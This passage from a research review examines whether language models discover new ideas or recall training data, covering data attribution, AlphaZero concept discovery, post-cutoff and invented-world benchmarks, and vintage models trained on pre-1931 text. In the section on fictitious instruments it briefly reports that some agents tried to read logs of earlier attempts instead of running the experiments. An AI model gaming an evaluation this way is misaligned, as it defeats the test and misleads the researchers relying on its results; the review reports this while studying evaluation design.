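Deleting a whole category of data gives a more informative test, because the experimenter knows what the method ought to find. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction. For outputs that only the model trained on all the data got right, it checked whether influence functions ranked the deleted sentences highly. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the construction. For facts about the world, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two,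 and some were little more than a place and a date.

The weak results for facts may come partly from how the methods calculate influence. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each one. TRAK, a popular method, found about 90% of the right documents when a single document taught each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 did. The share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%.

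Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss. The gradient for each word in a training document contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, so a word the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its gradient, even if that word states the fact. Averaging over the document dilutes the signal further. In a test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added, removing the factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring words raised one simple method's success from 1% to 100%.

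### Examples from post-training

The scores in the Ruis study cover only pretraining, although the models that gave the answers had also been fine-tuned on example conversations. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) begins to fill this gap by applying influence scores to the fine-tuning conversations of OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

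Tracing is more difficult in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training examples. Deleting an early attempt changes the model, which changes every later attempt, so the retraining comparison soon involves two different sets of data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores each attempt the model generates during training and uses the scores to filter out attempts with spurious reasoning. *RL-IF* (2026) also applies influence functions to online reinforcement learning, while Dagli and colleagues leave this kind of training as an open problem for their method.

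If a trick began in one of the model's own attempts, a log of those attempts might show when it first appeared and how training made it more common. The investigator would still have to find out whether human writing had led to the first successful attempt.

### What a flat spread of influence can mean

Suppose an attribution method assigns every document in the corpus only a tiny influence on some impressive answer. We would expect this if the idea were new, but there are several other possible explanations.

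| Explanation | Why every score is small | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is common in the corpus | Deleting one of 10,000 descriptions of merge sort leaves 9,999 | Delete all the descriptions together and retrain |
| The model used a general skill | Many documents each taught it a little of the procedure | Check whether the same documents influence other questions that need the skill |
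| The method missed the source | Approximations diluted the score, or the sample left the document out | Plant invented facts and see whether the method finds their sources |
| The idea is new | No document contains it | Remove its closest relatives, retrain, and see whether the model still produces it |

The Ruis study shows why small influences are weak evidence of invention. Individual documents had little influence on the answers to the slope questions, but calculating a slope is a textbook procedure and the answers contained no new idea. The correlations between questions suggest that the model used a general skill. A model could also use a general skill to produce a new idea, as mathematicians use ordinary algebra to prove new theorems, so finding the skill does not show where the decisive step came from.

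Estimation error is also a serious possibility. In the experiments with invented facts, every answer had known sources, but standard methods failed to identify them when there were many. An investigator who didn't know the sources could easily have concluded that the model was drawing on the whole corpus.

Deleting groups of documents would be more convincing than scoring them one at a time. Dai and colleagues did this for grammar by deleting the most influential sentences that did not contain the construction being tested. Accuracy fell further than when they deleted the same number of random sentences, so the model had learned partly from indirect evidence. Testing a suspected new idea this way would mean deleting every document known to contain a related idea and retraining the model. This is possible for small open models but extremely expensive for the systems whose ideas attract the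 most attention.

A large influence is more useful, if retraining confirms it, because it identifies a source. It also distinguishes copying from mere overlap, which text similarity alone may not do. Dagli and colleagues planted benchmark problems in a model's training data and found that a text-similarity method retrieved the copies about equally well whether or not the model had memorised them.

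### Looking for new concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers can also search for a new concept inside the model instead of tracing an output back to its data. The most developed example comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human concepts could be read from its network. AlphaZero had no human-written training data from which to learn these concepts, but they were not new to humanity.

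In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not have. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers represented a concept as a vector, another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

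To find candidates, they took positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search produces a tree of possible continuations, including the line it prefers and lines it considers worse. For each position, the researchers looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. If the point of a plan was to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours simple vectors with many zeros. An earlier version of the paper, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested the approach on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the conditions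 held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 76% for a set of more complex concepts from another chess program.

Many of the candidates were useless or already known, so the researchers applied two filters:

- For teachability, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
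- For novelty, they collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number in human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main patterns in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, and the largest gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

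The study had four players and no control group, so it is a proof of concept. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and studying strange solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. The novelty filter also compares positions in games, so it could let through an idea that grandmasters knew but seldom played. In one example, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the enemy king and later gave up its queen for long-term advantage. Players already knew each element, and Schut and colleagues say the novelty is in combining them. In Boden's classification, this looks more like combination or exploration than a change to the rules of chess thinking.

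The method would be much harder to apply to language models. A language model normally writes one continuation and has no search tree of rejected alternatives with reliable values attached. Chess also has an agreed measure of playing strength, and AlphaZero's preferred moves are good enough to use as the correct answers, whereas a proposed scientific concept may take years to test.

The comparison with human knowledge is the greatest obstacle. AlphaZero had not trained on human games, so they provided separate evidence of what humans knew. A language model learns from human writing, so a pattern missing from a sample of that writing may have come from text the sample left out. A few thousand positions can represent grandmaster chess reasonably well, but no sample of that size could represent everything people have written about biology.

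Mathematics and programming are most like chess because a checker can separate successful attempts from failed ones. Researchers could look for vectors that distinguish the two, then use the model from before reinforcement learning as both the student and the baseline for novelty. A vector that passed these tests would be evidence that the model acquired something during reinforcement learning. To show that nobody had thought of it before, researchers would have to search human work separately.

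## How can a test rule out memory when the training data are secret?

Corpus search and data attribution both require the training corpus, which the companies behind the leading models keep secret. Outside researchers can still write questions whose answers the model could not have recalled, so a correct reply must come from something other than memory. They do this by using findings newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, disguising old findings, or inventing a world with its own laws.

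### Findings newer than the model

If a model does better on findings from before its training cutoff than on equally hard ones from after it, it probably remembers some of the older ones. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with research agents, language models that can write and run code. It used 30 papers about the behaviour of language models from major machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. For each paper, an agent received the research question, datasets and evaluation criteria, but not the experimental design or conclusion. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long prompt. The original paper found that accuracy was highest when the information was at the start or end and lowest when it was in the middle.

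The agent had to plan an experiment, run it and write a conclusion. Another model then split this conclusion and the published one into individual claims and matched them. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports and the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The best agent, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model, averaged 46.7 out of 100. Most runs took place in August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but the check for memory is still useful.

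Tasks from newer papers may also be harder, which would look like a memory effect. Wang and colleagues therefore graded each task by the number of experimental steps, the controls it needed and the complexity of the analysis. For each of two models, they then compared only tasks of the same grade.

| Model and cutoff | Difficulty | Average F1, tasks from before the cutoff | Average F1, tasks from after the cutoff |
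|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 1 June 2024 | Easy | 58.9 (2 tasks) | 42.1 (5 tasks) |
| | Medium | 31.9 (5 tasks) | 33.6 (8 tasks) |
| | Hard | 15.4 (2 tasks) | 24.8 (8 tasks) |
| GPT-5, 30 September 2024 | Easy | 62.3 (6 tasks) | 61.6 (1 task) |
| | Medium | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
| | Hard | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

The older tasks have the higher average in three of the six rows and the lower in the rest. Strong contamination should have favoured them at every level of difficulty, so Wang and colleagues see no strong sign of it. They call the check coarse because the cutoff dates are approximate, the make-up of the training data is unknown and the groups are small. The largest gap, 21 points for GPT-5 on medium tasks, points towards memory. But scores within those groups varied so much that the gap is slightly under two standard errors, and the largest of six gaps is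 more likely to be big by chance. The check could easily have missed a memory effect of ten points.

Dates can also mislead because preprints and forum posts may reveal a result before the paper appears. The agents could have searched the web for the papers too. Wang and colleagues could not block particular pages for the commercial agents, so they read the agents' logs and found no attempts to look up the papers.

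They also argue that the task itself offers some protection, since an agent that has seen the paper must still write working code and draw its conclusion from real output. This protection is only partial, because an agent that remembers the dip in the middle of the prompt knows which experiment to run and what pattern to look for in noisy results. On at least one task, though, the agents behaved as if they remembered nothing useful. The original researchers had measured racial bias in medical advice by removing every sign of race from clinical notes and then adding back one label at a time. All four agents instead added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, and two of them scored zero.

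Scoring by rediscovery has another weakness for studying novelty, because it counts a new and correct idea as an error if it differs from the published one. This seems to have been uncommon in *FIRE-Bench*. Depending on the agent, 4.5% to 10.9% of unmatched claims were plausible alternatives, and most of the others contradicted the published paper or were off topic.

Date comparisons also stop working as models are trained on newer data. All 30 papers predate the cutoff of a model with a 2026 cutoff, so the researchers have to keep adding new ones. A model trained only on text from before some historical date could be tested on decades of later findings.

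### Old findings in disguise

A disguised test keeps a known finding but removes the words that might give it away. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues proposed turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without technical terms in an early abstract for *AInstein*. Their full study (2025) used 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem statement that was supposed to contain no hint of the solution. Another model drafted a solution without searching the web and revised it until two critics accepted it. A judge model then decided whether the solution was feasible and complete, and whether it matched the published one.

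When GPT-OSS-120B wrote the drafts, between 70% and 74% of the solutions succeeded, but only 17% to 19% matched the paper behind the problem. Mishra and colleagues take this gap as evidence of problem-solving rather than recall. The gap does show that the model seldom reproduced that paper, but it could still have been recalling another one. For example, one problem was to make a type of neural network's confidence estimates accurate. The published solution drew on models of the brain, while the language models proposed two statistical methods that Mishra and colleagues describe as well explored. Such an answer can count as a success that doesn't match the paper, even though it contains no new method.

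A match between a model's proposal and a published paper doesn't rule out memory either. On a problem about storing data arranged in hierarchies, two models proposed moving a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that retrieves a whole pattern from part of it, into hyperbolic space. This was the central idea of the published paper. But machine-learning researchers had used hyperbolic space for hierarchies for years, since its geometry has room for branching trees, so the word "hierarchical" in the problem was a strong hint. The paper itself could also have been in the training data. Mishra and colleagues concede that some of the papers may have been public before the models' training cutoffs (June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B).

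The models did worse when the solution came from a distant field. One paper had sped up AI agents by borrowing a trick from computer processors, which start on a likely next instruction before they know whether they will need it. Both models suggested ordinary software improvements, such as storing earlier results for reuse. This fits the idea that models have trouble applying a method from one field to another, but it is only one selected example. The success rates are also uncertain, because nobody built the proposed solutions. When a different model acted as judge, the success rate rose from 74% to 84% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 35% to 50% for Mistral-24B, a smaller model.

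Writing the disguise is risky because the writer knows the answer. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises this objection to rediscovery experiments in general, arguing that designers may unintentionally let their knowledge in through how they represent the data. For example, someone who lists distance and mass as the variables in a gravity problem has already ruled out colour and temperature.

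### One model, five episodes, with and without names

A more direct check is to give the same model the same problem with and without the disguise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this with an open model of 20 billion parameters. In each trial, the model had to choose which of two candidate theories was a reinterpretation, meaning that it made the same predictions as an existing theory with less machinery. Einstein's relativity, for example, kept the predictions of Hendrik Lorentz's theory but dropped the aether, the medium light was supposed to travel through.

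The researchers tested the model on three historical episodes and two cases they had constructed. The model saw each one 12 times with the real names, 12 times with every name replaced, and 12 times with the names replaced and without the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Episode | Real names | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
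|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling rather than judging on these episodes, and makes no claim beyond them. It reports that guessing would match the model's performance on the named trials only about once in 200 million attempts. That figure treats the 60 trials as independent, but they are 12 repetitions of each of five questions. A model that has learned one famous story will get it right all 12 times, so those answers shouldn't count as 12 separate pieces of evidence.

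Counting each episode once gives much weaker results. With names, the model did better than chance on all five episodes, which would happen by luck about 3% of the time. Hiding the names lowered its accuracy on four episodes and made no difference on the fifth. If names had no effect, all four changes would be decreases about 6% of the time. The paper's own paired test gives 3%. Names therefore probably mattered to this model on these questions, but five episodes are too few to estimate how much they matter in general, and one small model does not represent the largest systems well.

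The explanation is also less clear from the separate rows than from the totals. Hiding the names did not disguise relativity, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Without relativity, the model was right in only 17 of the 48 trials with hidden names (35%), so it was leaning towards the wrong answer rather than guessing.

The results on the constructed cases are the hardest to explain by memory. Showing the names raised accuracy from 25% to 83%, even though these cases never happened and so had no history to recall. The cases may have resembled textbook examples, but names also carry information. A physicist who reads "mass" instead of "Q7" knows that the quantity is probably positive and stays the same from one day to the next. Disguising the names can therefore lower a model's score by removing facts that any reasoner would use. *PhysGym*,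 a set of interactive physics problems, addresses this by letting researchers adjust how much prior knowledge a model is given and see how performance changes with each level of description.

### Worlds with invented laws

A test set in an invented world doesn't need to disguise known laws, because the world's laws are not in any book and the agent has to find them by experiment. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) built such worlds for *NewtonBench* by altering 12 real laws of physics. They wrote each law as a tree of operations and changed some of the operations, for instance by turning a square into a cube or a sum into a product. They placed each of the 108 resulting laws in three settings of increasing complexity, which gave 324 tasks.

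In the simplest setting, the agent chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force. In harder settings, the force is hidden inside a larger system, and the agent might see only how an object moves. It must then work out the force from that motion, using other equations it is given. An answer is correct if its formula is equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants.

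GPT-5, the strongest of the 11 models, found 72.9% of the laws. It found 92.4% of the least altered laws in the simplest setting, but only 29.9% of the most altered laws in the most complex one. Models without extended reasoning all scored below 10% overall. When Zheng and colleagues added a little noise to the measurements, GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped by 13–15%. A tool for running code helped the weaker models but slightly hurt the stronger ones, apparently because they used it to refine a formula that fitted fairly well instead of looking for a better one.

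*NewtonBench* prevents a model from answering by reciting a law, but the original law may still influence the model's search. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tests for this influence by pairing each familiar world with a "twisted twin". For example, gravity falls with distance as r^(−2) in the familiar world and as r^(−2.3) in the twin, so a model that relies on recall will be right about the first but wrong about the second.

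Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief, describes the conflict:

odds after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data under the new law / probability of the data under the familiar law)

If an agent initially considers the familiar law 1,000 times more likely than the twisted one, the data must favour the twisted law by more than 1,000 to 1 before the agent should switch. A failure could therefore mean that the agent kept the familiar law despite sufficient evidence against it, or that its data were too weak to justify switching.

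Chauhan planned 60 trials with a Claude Code agent but had graded only 22 when the study was written up, two in familiar worlds and 20 in twins. Chauhan scored each answer on whether it predicted new data and whether it had the right form. In the twins, eight answers passed the prediction test and five recovered the hidden law.

For gravity, the agent recovered the unfamiliar exponent in four of five trials, once by noticing that the orbit slowly rotated, which it would not do under r^(−2). Only one of the five answers predicted the later motion well enough, possibly because small errors built up over several orbits. For drag, all five answers predicted the motion well, but only one had the right exponent. In one of the other four trials, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it reported the textbook exponent of 1 because that was simpler. This shows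 that an agent can find evidence for an unfamiliar law and then discard it. The study included only two trials in familiar worlds, too few to measure how much familiarity affects the success rate.

Other studies have found similar lapses. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that models can't reliably select the best laws they generate. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one model recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis in about a quarter of its categorised failures on *NewtonBench*. In many others, it made claims that its own measurements didn't support. A harness that kept a running record of hypotheses and evidence raised accuracy on *NewtonBench* by up to a fifth over the best alternative. Low scores on invented worlds therefore partly reflect poor record-keeping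 and judgement, which makes them weaker evidence that the model couldn't think of the right law.

### Fictitious instruments

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British research funding agency ARIA, moved further from real science in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, each with about five rules that differ from those on Earth. An agent system called Albert explored each world for up to 24 hours, using three to six fictitious instruments. It used one model in several roles, such as proposing hypotheses, choosing which to test and carrying out the experiment. Rowstron and Chadha have not published the rules, so as to keep the worlds out of future training data.

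GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three rules, and some rules were not found by any model tested. Newer models did much better than those from six months earlier.

The scoring is generous. Each model had three attempts at each world and only the best one counted, so a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a world on each attempt would get credit for it about 70% of the time. Wrong rules were not penalized, so a long list of guesses could score as well as a short, careful theory. But a partly correct rule earned no credit.

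Answers can leak even when a test uses an invented world. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate the runs from one another. They also worry that if language models help to write the worlds, the rules may be easy for language models to guess. Chauhan claims only that freshly generated worlds are "contamination-resistant, not contamination-proof".

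The designer of a world may not know everything that is true in it. In a set of Chauhan's worlds about conserved quantities, agents repeatedly found a quantity that he had not intended to include but that was conserved to within numerical error.

### A new concept or a search among known forms?

The exponent −2.3 in the gravity twin is unfamiliar, but the idea that a force falls as a power of distance is standard in physics textbooks. A program could assume that the force is a constant times powers of the two masses and the distance, and try every exponent of size 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. A laptop could compare all 29,791 (31 × 31 × 31) formulas with the data in seconds, and the program would find the law without any new concept. A language model that finds it may have done something similar with fewer guesses. In Boden's terms, this is exploration within an existing style of thought.

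Neither study includes a blind search of this kind, which would be a useful baseline. Zheng and colleagues left out standard equation-fitting programs because these can't handle tasks where the law is hidden inside a larger system. Chauhan has yet to add a baseline, and so treats any effect of the model's prior knowledge as a hypothesis. The altered laws in *NewtonBench* are more varied than a list of exponents, but they come from a fixed set of operations on variables that the agent is told about.

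Worlds with missing variables come closer to requiring a new concept. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 worlds where an agent releases particles, watches how they move and has to explain why. Some contain invisible particles or extra dimensions that the instructions don't mention. To pass, an agent has to predict new trajectories with an error below 10% and explain the physics well enough to satisfy a judge model using a rubric written by experts. The strongest of 11 models passed about half the worlds but consistently failed those with hidden structure. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, so a model can fit a formula to the motion without having the idea behind it.

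An agent that inferred an invisible particle would meet King's standard of inventing a concept that is missing from a problem's starting vocabulary. But dark matter is a famous example of the same idea and appears in the training data of any model trained on physics, so the agent would be applying a known concept in an unfamiliar setting. Most invented worlds have this limit, because their designers have to write the laws as computer code using ideas they already have, which are probably in the training data too. It is therefore much easier to guarantee that a particular fact about an invented world is absent from the training data than to guarantee that a concept is.

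Some concepts also arise without any experiment to base a test on. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight episodes in which particle physicists formed new concepts, and finds that a mathematical requirement came first in four of them. For instance, physicists proposed the charm quark so that certain reactions would cancel out in the theory, and experiments later confirmed it. An agent that only fits laws to measurements would never face that kind of problem. Unpublished mathematics problems are closer to it, since the agent has to produce a proof instead of fitting a dataset.

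### One success under three tests

Suppose a model analyses records from a fleet of electric delivery vans and proposes that battery wear grows with the square of the number of fast charges since the van last stood idle overnight. A research group had already published the same law, three months after the model's training cutoff. Each kind of test would support a different conclusion.

| Test | The successful result | What it would establish | What could still explain it |
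|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | The model finds the law from the records, although the paper is newer than its cutoff | The model probably didn't copy the published paper | A preprint, a mechanic's forum post, or a similar law for another kind of battery |
| Disguise | The model still finds it when vans become "units", fast charges "event A" and idle nights "event B" | The model didn't need the names to find the law | It recognised the shape of the curve, or took the hint that event B was worth recording |
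| Invented world | In a simulation where the exponent is 1.7 and the count resets only after two idle nights in a row, the model finds both changes | The model used the data, since the published law would have given the wrong answer | It searched through powers and reset rules until a combination fitted |

Failures would be informative too. If the model found the law in the original records but reported an exponent of 2 in the simulation, it was probably relying on text from its training data. If it failed only under the disguise, the researchers would have to check whether an expert could solve the disguised version, because the new labels might have removed information needed to solve it.

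Even a model that passed all three tests might have borrowed its central idea, that rest can undo damage. The corpus is sure to contain many descriptions of muscles recovering overnight. The researchers could make the test harder by leaving idle nights out of the records, so that the model had to propose a hidden process of recovery and ask for the data to check it. A model that did this would have introduced the concept into the problem by itself, but the researchers would still have to find out whether it had read about the concept elsewhere.

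## Can a model trained only on old text reach later discoveries?

Researchers who can't see a company's training data can train their own model and choose all the text it learns from. If they use only text from before a certain date, they can test the model on later discoveries. The AI researcher Owain Evans named these "vintage" models. Researchers can use real discoveries and the evidence scientists had at the time, so they don't have to invent a world with its own laws. Text from before 1931 is also out of copyright in the United States, so developers can publish it for others to search.

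### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described the best-known version of the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model on knowledge up to 1911, then see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test of general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*.

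A more detailed version, called the Einstein test, has five steps:

1. The developers hand over the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The system can train on this collection and gets no other outside information.
3. The testers describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without stressing the facts that later turned out to matter.
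4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible in the period, they supply the data. If it was not possible, the system can design another approach, which the experts have to carry out.
5. The test ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

The pass mark gives no credit for a good wrong answer. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was a serious rival to Einstein's, but it predicted that gravity does not bend light. A model that reached Nordström's theory from 1911 text would fail, even though very few physicists could do the same.

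The difficulty also depends heavily on the cutoff. By the end of 1911, Einstein had already proposed that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, and used this to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians knew how to describe curved spaces. A model with Hassabis's cutoff would have many of the parts of general relativity, but still have to connect gravity to curvature and find the equation for how matter produces that curvature. That would be a great achievement, even if Boden would call some of it combination. Zahavy (2026) considers the theory out of reach for language models in *LLMs can't jump*, because so few observations pointed towards it.

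### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, ran a harder test by training a model called Machina Mirabilis only on pre-1900 text, which predates Einstein's first paper. Hla wanted to see whether the model could produce quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. The prompts described phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

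The model mostly failed. 张 reports that it could write plausible physics but usually imitated the phrasing of old texts without capturing how the phenomena were related. Its most interesting answer was that in the photoelectric effect, light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of the light quantum.

Einstein's explanation contained more than pulses, though. It said that each quantum carries an energy proportional to the light's frequency, which gives a formula for the energy of the fastest electrons:

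K = hf − W

Here f is the light's frequency, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts (eV). A quantum of violet light carries about 3.1 eV, which leaves 0.8 eV for the electron. A quantum of red light carries only about 1.8 eV, so red light frees no electrons at ordinary brightness. An answer that mentions pulses but doesn't connect their energy to frequency can't be used to predict these results.

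The idea of pulses may not have originated with the model either. In the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the aether. If the corpus included Stokes's lectures, or articles about them, the model may have applied a then-current idea about X-rays to ordinary light. That would still be a good move, but a search of the corpus could establish how small a step it was.

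The prompts also contained large hints. For general relativity, Hla included Einstein's elevator thought experiment. A person in a closed elevator that accelerates upwards through empty space feels pressed to the floor, just as on Earth. Light crossing the elevator would curve towards the floor, so if gravity and acceleration have the same effects, gravity must bend light too. Einstein had the underlying idea in 1907 and later called it the happiest thought of his life. A model given this idea in the prompt only has to work out the consequences.

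### The largest vintage model

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a much larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They suggest testing vintage models on later inventions such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but have not yet reported such a test.

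They began by measuring how surprising later events were to the model, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

A 100-byte description with a surprise of 1 bit per byte has a probability of 2 to the power of −100. If the surprise rises to 1.5, the description becomes about a thousand trillion times less probable. The average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

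This curve is good evidence that the cutoff had an effect, but weak evidence about which ideas the model could reach. A description can be improbable because it contains an unfamiliar name or a word that did not exist in 1930. A model could also give a low probability to a report of the first heart transplant and still be able to work out that surgeons might attempt one.

The most direct evidence on new abilities comes from computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. The developers showed vintage models several short Python programs, then gave them problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A model got credit for a problem if any of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on web text, which includes code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale.

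All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing one plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues say this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the line of code has about 77 characters and changing one at a time gives roughly 7,000 variants. But talkie's corpus certainly included the fact that subtraction undoes addition, and it probably included descriptions of letter ciphers. The model generalized beyond its training text by applying an old idea in a notation it had never been trained on, but the program contains no new concept.

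talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on web text. The twin did better on average, though the two were similar on core language and arithmetic tasks. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The developers attribute the rest to poor scans and a different mix of subjects. Both models are available in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection, so other researchers can give them the same problem and see how much the training text matters.

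No larger vintage model seems to have appeared since. In May, Constantin (2026) listed five recent releases in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, and talkie was the largest. Constantin also built a model with 340 million parameters for about $80. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a vintage model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022. The supply of old text is limited, so vintage models may stay years behind the strongest modern ones.

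### Checking a 1913 model for leaks

These tests fail if later knowledge gets into the training data, a problem known as temporal leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure it. The researchers trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on about two and a half passes through a corpus of 54 billion tokens. They also built the tokenizer from old text, because a modern one would reserve tokens for modern words.

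For the leakage tests, they collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured surprise, much as talkie's developers had. Surprise rose around the cutoff for the vintage models but stayed flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model that had probably read about events from the whole period. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that recent events are just harder to predict from their wording.

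They then asked the models what they knew about 1,744 of the events. Another language model judged the answers by two standards. The strict one required the correct year and some correct information not given in the question, while the relaxed one didn't require the year. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' relaxed scores and the untuned models' scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would get about 25%.

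| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | School science | Events before cutoff recalled | Events after cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 22.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The small leakage figures are weak evidence that little leaked, because a model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of any leaked material. Under the strict standard, TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of the earlier events and about one of the 1,168 later ones. If it recalled leaked events as easily as earlier ones, that single success would suggest that about 16 later events were in the corpus. The true number could be much higher, because leaked events were probably harder to recall, since a leak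 might be one page in millions.

talkie shows how much the strict test can miss. It scored 0.0% on later events, yet its developers found that it knew details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 also reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. When its developers asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three New Deal laws. It dated two of them to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. The strict standard would reject an answer with the wrong year, but a garbled memory of a later discovery could be enough to spoil an Einstein test.

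### How later knowledge gets in

Later knowledge can reach a vintage model at every stage, from the library catalogue to the final question. Levine and colleagues describe such models as "contamination-free by construction", but their own examples show that this is only a goal.

**Misdated documents.** A library may date a journal by the year it began, even if it ran for decades. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes. Scientific journals are especially risky because many that were running in 1913 still exist. A single misdated volume of a physics journal could contain the discovery in full.

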